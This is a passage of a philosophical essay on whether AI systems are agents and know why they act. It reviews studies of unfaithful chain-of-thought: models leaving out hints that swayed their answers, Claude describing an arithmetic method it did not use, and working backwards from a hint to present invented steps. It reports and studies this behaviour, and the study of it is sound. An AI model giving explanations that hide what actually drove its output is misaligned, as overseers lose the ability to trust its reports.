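Being influenced by something irrelevant doesn't rule out responding to reasons. If it did, the shoppers who favoured the stockings on the right wouldn't count as responding to reasons either. Claude's failure in the fishing game is more serious because Claude ignored reasons that mattered to the task. Its choices don't show whether it failed to recognise that another animal had become better, or recognised this but didn't act on it. The difference matters under Fischer and Ravizza's moderate standard, which demands much more of recognition than of action. GPT-5 switched late, once the advantage was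 large enough, which looks more like the understandable pattern that this standard requires.

Current models therefore seem to respond to some reasons, but less dependably than an attentive adult does. None of these experiments tested responsiveness to moral reasons, which Fischer and Ravizza also require. The objection about conformity weakens each time a model correctly handles an unfamiliar case that no stored answer would fit. The rest of the objection concerns the process inside the model, about which there is still little evidence.

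### What counts as one agent

All these comparisons assume that we know which thing to compare with a person. When the baker sets a price, there is one obvious candidate. The purchasing system offers at least four:

- The model is the file of trained numbers that produces the text. The hotel chain's competitors may be using the same one.
- A running copy is one use of that model, such as this morning's negotiation with a mill.
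- The character is the persona that the copy presents, perhaps a polite buyer with a name.
- The combined system is the model together with its instructions, records and tools.

Sekatskaya, following work by Beckmann and Butlin, favours treating the running copy as the agent, because information and intentions carry forward from each step to the next within one conversation. On this view, it makes sense to say that the system believed at nine o'clock that the mill had flour to sell. But a copy may exist for only a few minutes, so it is odd to think of it as pursuing a target for the whole quarter. Sekatskaya thinks a fully developed digital agent would need lasting memory and a stable personality.

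Dispositions seem to belong more to the model. In the potion game, runs of the same model differed little from one another, while people differed a lot. Molinaro and colleagues got mixed results when they told models to act as a university student in a psychology study. GPT-5 went on repeating itself as before, but Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through all six potions in a regular cycle about ten times on average, compared with fewer than twice without the instruction.

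Efficacy belongs mainly to the combined system of a model and the program that gives it tools and manages its work. METR always tests the two together. Performance also depends on whether the model can write out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of between 8 minutes and an hour when it must answer without written reasoning. That estimate used different tasks from METR's, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but it shows that a horizon describes a model under particular conditions.

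Running more copies of an AI system does not necessarily produce a greater agent. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or copies could divide them up. A thousand copies buying flour in a thousand towns could have enormous efficacy even if they could not, alone or together, carry out a plan that takes a person a month.

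The combined system is probably the best comparison for the baker, since it holds the target, keeps the records and places the orders. It can also outlast its parts. If the hotel chain replaced the model overnight with a newer one and kept everything else, the mills might not notice, and the system would carry on much as a company does when its staff change. But if a mill asked the next morning why yesterday's offer had been so high, the new model could answer only from the records.

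## Whether AI systems know why they act

If the mill asks why as soon as the offer arrives, the model that made the offer is still running and can answer. Suppose it writes that it offered £310 a tonne because flour is scarce. The scarcity may have had nothing to do with the offer. Even if it did, the model may only be guessing, as anyone who follows the flour trade could. Researchers have studied both possibilities, mostly by adapting psychologists' tests for people.

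### Hints that models leave out

An explanation is faithful to the extent that the reasons it gives match what produced the output. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues tested this in language models by adding cues to the questions, such as an answer that a supposed expert favoured. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that these cues shifted the models' answers, but the models' step-by-step explanations did not mention them. Similarly, nobody in the stocking experiment mentioned position, although it had influenced which stockings people chose.

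Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test in 2025 on reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long "chain of thought" before they answer. The researchers asked each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. If the hint changed the answer, a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned it. According to Young, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so 39% of the time. The chains that left the hint out were longer than the ones that mentioned it, so a detailed chain isn't a sign of a faithful one. When training led models to exploit hints more often, their chains of thought mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

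Those two models were from early 2025. Young tested 12 models, including DeepSeek-R1 again, on 498 questions with six kinds of hint, including a user's suggested answer and information the model shouldn't have used. The rates ranged from 39.7% for a ByteDance model to 89.9% for a newer DeepSeek model, and depended more on a model's developer and training method than on its size. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little.

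Young also counted keywords and found that about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers. He takes this to suggest that models recognise the influence and suppress it. But final answers are usually much shorter, so they may leave out the hint along with other details. Whatever the explanation, the mill would see only the final answer.

### Carrying the one

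Planted hints show that an explanation leaves something out. Researchers can sometimes also look inside a model and compare its explanation with what it did. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the network estimates the rough size of the sum, while another works out its last digit. For example, if the first path puts the sum between 88 and 97 and the second gives a last digit of 5, the answer must be 95.

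When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. It had actually used a different method. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it. This is close to Nisbett and Wilson's theory that people explain their behaviour by what usually causes such behaviour.

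Claude was wrong about its method, and people make that kind of mistake too. In the home-rental study, fewer than half of the participants correctly described their whole method of choosing. Claude was right about its aim, which was to add two numbers, so Anscombe could treat its answer about carrying as poor psychology that doesn't affect its reason for writing 95.

In a case that is harder to excuse, the researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily calculate, and gave it a hint about the answer. Claude sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead to that result. It then presented those steps as its reasons for the answer, although it had chosen them to fit the hint. In similar cases without a hint, Claude claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. This finding is weaker because their method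 captures only a fraction of what happens in the network, even for short prompts, so they may have missed the calculation.

### Explanations that help to predict

A study from February 2026 gives explanations more credit. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reason that if an explanation is faithful, it should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. They had 18 models answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease, and explain their answers. Five other models then predicted what the first model would say about a similar patient, once without seeing its explanation and once after reading it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

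gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanations and 86% with them, the explanations have removed 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. A gain of 100% would mean the explanations made the model perfectly predictable, and a negative gain would mean they misled the predictors.

Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with gains of 11% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. But about 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were so misleading that all five predictors guessed wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to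 swerve.

These results are more consistent with the planted-hint tests than they seem. A hint, like the position of the stockings, changes the answer without being a good reason for it. A patient's age and chest pain, like the size and kitchen of a rental home, are things the decision is supposed to depend on. People are also much better at reporting the second kind of influence than the first. The case of the car suggests that when a model relies on something it has no good justification for, its explanation may cite a principle instead.

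But an explanation might help someone predict a model's answers without revealing anything specific to that model. Any sensible remark about heart disease, for example, might help someone guess how a sensible model will answer. Mayne and colleagues therefore compared each model's explanations with those of other models that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped more, even when the other models were stronger, so they seem to contain information about that model that the other explanations lack.

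### What a model knows that an observer doesn't

This is Nisbett and Wilson's test for privileged access, with a second model as the observer. Binder and colleagues applied a similar test in 2024 and found that a model could predict its own behaviour better than another model with the same information. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out that Binder's team had first trained the model to make such predictions, and that it may have succeeded by simulating its own response. Similarly, a person can learn something about whether she would panic in a lift by imagining herself in one, without inspecting the mechanism that would make her panic.

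Plunkett and colleagues (2025) tried to rule out guessing. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) describes the method. Researchers train a model to choose on behalf of invented characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. A random procedure sets how much weight he gives to noise, price and other features, and the training data contain only his choices, never these weights. The researchers then ask the model for the weights in a separate conversation, where it can't look back at what it chose. The model can't work them out from common sense, because Samsa's tastes are arbitrary.

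The models in Plunkett's study reported the weights accurately, but Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models might have stored a fact about their preferences during training, without observing how those preferences affected their choices. The same doubt applied to the participant who already knew that she hated small homes. The doubt is about how the model knows its preferences, and it doesn't rule out that the model knows them.

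Some apparent self-knowledge turns out to be no better than an outside observer's guess. After writing a sentence, a model can sometimes correctly state its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. Song and colleagues (2025) asked models for either a "crazy" or a "factual" sentence. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026), the models generally reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual one, whatever the setting. A different model that read the prompt and the sentence could guess the temperature just as well.

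The experiments that come closest to observing introspection in a model plant a concept in its internal activity. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the activity of Anthropic's models when he asked them about a word such as "dust", then subtracted their average activity for other words to get a pattern that roughly represents dust. He added this pattern to a model's activity while asking whether it detected an injected thought. A version of the prompt in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) states that the researcher will inject a thought on half of the trials, so the model can't do well by always saying yes.

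At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. It had to report detecting something before it used the word, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own output. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to detect one. Lindsey also checked that the injections didn't make the model say yes more often to unrelated questions. In many failures, the concept affected the answer without the model detecting it. For example, after an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting anything and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

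Singh and colleagues argue that the successes show less than they seem to. In this experiment, something is odd on exactly the trials where someone has altered the model's internal activity, so a model that can only detect oddness would answer every trial correctly. They added a condition in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept and nobody altered its internal activity directly. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download, often reported an injection here too, even after the researchers told them to distinguish an injection from the prompt's influence. Singh and colleagues couldn't run this test on Lindsey's models, which only Anthropic can alter.

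Singh and colleagues also re-examined a 2025 study by Ji-An and colleagues, in which models learned to predict labels that the researchers had computed from the models' internal activity. A simple classifier that saw only the input words did at least as well. When Singh and colleagues changed the labels so that the meaning of the sentences didn't help predict them, the models did little better than they would have by always guessing the most common label. In the original study, the models had probably been classifying sentences by meaning rather than using information about their internal activity.

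Their more demanding objection is that even real privileged access isn't enough for introspection in the strong sense. A smoke alarm responds to smoke without representing anything about smoke alarms. Similarly, a rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever internal activity passed some threshold could be perfectly accurate without monitoring anything as its own state. On this view, a model must represent the fact that it is in a certain state, and accuracy alone can't show that it does. This seems right about introspection, but knowing one's reasons may not require such a representation. The baker can know that she raised her price because of flour costs by thinking only about flour, without any thoughts about her mental states.

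In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal workings of eight open-weight models and asked them whether anything had changed. They scored 0.5007 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet in two of the models, a simple statistical probe of the same internal activity could tell whether he had interfered, with 75% accuracy in one and 95.8% in the other. One model always gave the same answer about whether anything had changed, but reported less confidence in it when something had. After special training, a model reported the interference almost perfectly. The information was available inside these models, but they lacked a way to put it into words.

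Ferrara's models were small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and his alterations differed from Lindsey's, so his result doesn't refute the 20% figure. Together, the studies are stronger evidence that models have privileged access to their lasting tendencies, such as how they weigh noise against price, than that they are aware of their current internal states. Access to lasting tendencies is probably more useful for explaining an offer to a mill.

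### When a true report has the wrong source

Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, found that a language model can learn to report its internal state accurately without the report depending on that state, which they call causal bypass. They trained small language models to report how active one of their own artificial neurons was at a given word. The reports were accurate on ordinary text. The researchers then overwrote the neuron's value while the model was running. For neurons in the later layers, the reports mostly didn't change to match, so the models must have been inferring the value from something that usually accompanied it.

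To fix this, they also overwrote the value during training and trained the model to report the new value. This removed most of the bypass and made the reports more accurate on unfamiliar material, such as text in Bengali. The skill didn't transfer to neurons or layers left out of the training. Although a neuron's activity isn't a reason, a purchasing system could bypass its reasons in the same way, by learning to write "owing to reduced regional supply" whenever its offers are high, because high offers and reduced supply usually go together.

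Atkinson and colleagues compared the preferences that models acted on with the ones they reported, using models that had learned the tastes of characters like Gregor Samsa. Early in training, one model's choices closely followed the weights it was meant to learn, with a correlation of 0.82, but the weights it reported had a correlation of only about 0.25 with its choices. Much later in training, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. For a long time, the model acted on preferences it couldn't state, much as Huckleberry Finn did on Arpaly's reading.

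Atkinson and colleagues then built 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair had learned the same character's tastes well, but only one could report them. For each model, they estimated how much every newly trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two patterns. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns, the average similarity was 0.34 in the models that reported accurately and 0.08 in the others. In the accurate models, choosing and reporting both relied most on the 38th layer. In the inaccurate ones, reporting still relied most on the 38th layer, but choosing relied most on the 49th. They suspect that the preferences had ended up in layers too late for the reporting process to use them. Even in the accurate models, the two processes differed considerably, and the tastes were artificially simple.

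Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) show in *Introspective Coupling* that a model's reports about its behaviour can stay accurate when that behaviour changes. They trained a model to say how its answer would differ without a certain cue, such as a hint in an exam question. The explanations used as training targets were based on the model's behaviour before this training, which then changed that behaviour slightly. For example, if the original model answered A with the hint and B without it, but the trained model answers B either way, the target explanation is that the hint changes the answer, even though it no longer does.

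The model had never seen a description of its new behaviour. Yet where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, its explanation fitted the new behaviour 79% of the time for exam questions, 82% for judgements about who was in the wrong in a personal story, and 63% for decisions to refuse a request. When the training did not also keep the model's behaviour close to the original, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

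Guo and colleagues then copied internal activity from the model's run on one question into its run on another, at many points in the network. When this shifted the answer, it tended to shift the explanation in the same direction. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without the restraint. This is good evidence that the same activity produced both the answer and the explanation. The result covers only explanations of whether removing a cue would change the answer, but we would need to ask the same question about the flour shortage.

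### A detective who follows himself

A purchasing system could pass all of these tests and still know its reasons only as Anscombe's detective knows what is in the shopper's basket, by observing it. Its reports would be true, better than an outside observer's, and produced by the same internal states as its offers. But they might have no influence on those offers, just as a barometer falls because of the same drop in pressure that brings a storm but does not affect the storm.

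Guo's result has the detective's direction of fit, because the behaviour changed first and the explanations changed to match it. Tang's training also teaches a model to fit its reports to the facts, by rewarding it for reporting whatever value the researchers put in. If engineers fed the output of Ferrara's probe back into a model's prompt, the model could report interference accurately too, but it would know about the interference only from the probe's output, as a patient knows her temperature from a thermometer.

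Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the shopper example. He inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into a conversation as though Claude Opus 4.1 had written it. When asked about the word on the next turn, the model called it an accident. But when he also planted the concept of bread in the model's activity from before that reply, the model accepted the word as intended. It seems to have compared what it had apparently written with what it had been about to write, and treated a mismatch as a mistake in what it wrote. Most people in the swapped-photograph experiment failed to notice such a mismatch.

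The comparison happened only afterwards, when someone asked, and did not stop the word from appearing. The experiment gives some evidence that a model can keep track of what it intended. But the planted concept also led the model to claim an output it hadn't produced, so its sense of authorship can be false.

Aoki and colleagues tested whether models could control their internal states. A model had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn it received a score based on whether its internal activity looked positive or negative, but it wasn't told what the score measured. Because the words were fixed, only a change in internal activity could raise the score. The four models showed some small effects, but not consistently. This failure matters less for practical knowledge than it might seem, because the baker controls her actions and knows what she is doing without watching herself,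 even though she couldn't increase the activity of a chosen brain region on request either.

### Reasons written before the action

A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it could guide what follows. Suppose the purchasing system writes that supplies should recover in August, that it will buy six weeks' worth of flour, and that it won't pay more than £310 a tonne. When a mill asks for £320, it refuses. When an order goes through at £330 by mistake, it cancels the order rather than changing the plan. The plan then works like a shopping list, because the system corrects its actions to match the plan.

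We can test whether a written reason guides the result by altering the reason. Lanham and colleagues cut short the chains of thought of Claude models or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answers changed. Young reports that the effect varied substantially from task to task. If the answer would have been the same without the reasoning, the reasoning looks like a justification for an answer already settled, even though it was written first. Written reasoning probably matters more on long tasks, because a model that can't do the whole calculation in one pass has to write down intermediate results and read them back.

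A plan can also guide a model's output without being written out. Anthropic asked Claude for a second line to rhyme with "grab it", and found that the model had selected "rabbit" before starting the line. When the researchers suppressed that concept, the line ended in "habit" instead. The plan shaped everything in the line before the rhyme, much as the orders of Anscombe's director guide the builders. It did so whether or not Claude could have reported it, whereas in the addition case Claude gave a report that guided nothing. Practical knowledge would require a plan that guides the action and that Claude can report.

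Even a plan that guides every step can leave out why the system adopted it. When a hint decides a model's answer and the chain of thought omits the hint, the model may still follow its written steps. If it does, each step correctly explains the next, but nothing in the text correctly explains why the model was heading towards that answer. Velleman's quarrelling man could likewise explain each sharp remark but not the quarrel. If the purchasing system favours a mill because it comes first on the list, its careful plan for dealing with that mill won't reveal the reason.

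Reasoning written in advance can give a system something like practical knowledge of what it is doing and of its more immediate aims, which is more than most after-the-fact explanations provide. Written reasoning can also make an invented reason come true, as Velleman's theory suggests. If a system invents the explanation that it raised its offer because of a shortage, and reads that line the next morning, it may lower the offer when the shortage ends.

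### With complete access

Even a system with complete access to its own workings wouldn't necessarily know its reasons better than people know theirs. A list of every number in the network during a decision is no more a reason than a perfect scan of the baker's brain would be. Someone has to interpret it, and in 2025 Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. The system would also have to interpret its own records, and it could misinterpret them.

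It would have one great advantage over a person, because with a saved copy of itself it could run the decision again. The baker can't go back to Monday morning and find out whether she would still have raised her price if she had felt no rivalry. The system could repeat its decision without the information about the shortage, then without the savings target, and see which change made the offer fall. If either reason would have been enough on its own, removing them one at a time might change nothing, so the system would also have to trace the steps between each reason and the offer. With both kinds of evidence, it could often answer Davidson's question about which of two reasons someone acted on. The experiments on people rarely answer that question for a single choice.

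Engineers with the same records and the same saved copy could find out just as much. The system's self-knowledge would then be better than ours without being privileged. That is fine if we only want the truth about why it acted, since people have private access to their own reasons and are still not very reliable about them.

Better knowledge of this sort could also become practical, as when Schwenkler's cook uses what she sees to get the shell out of the bowl. Suppose the purchasing system reran its decision before placing an order, found that it had picked a mill because it was first on the list, and chose again on price and quality. It would have learned its reason by observation, but it would be using that knowledge to bring its action into line with its aim. On Schwenkler's reading of Anscombe, that use matters more than how the system got the knowledge.

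A system with complete access to its own workings would sometimes find that it had no reason for what it did. If its final step is a random choice between £300 and £310, the shortage may explain why the offer was in that range, but nothing the system wanted or believed explains why it offered the higher figure. The baker would probably think of a reason if asked why she charged £3.20 instead of £3.10, whereas the system could check and truthfully answer that it had none.
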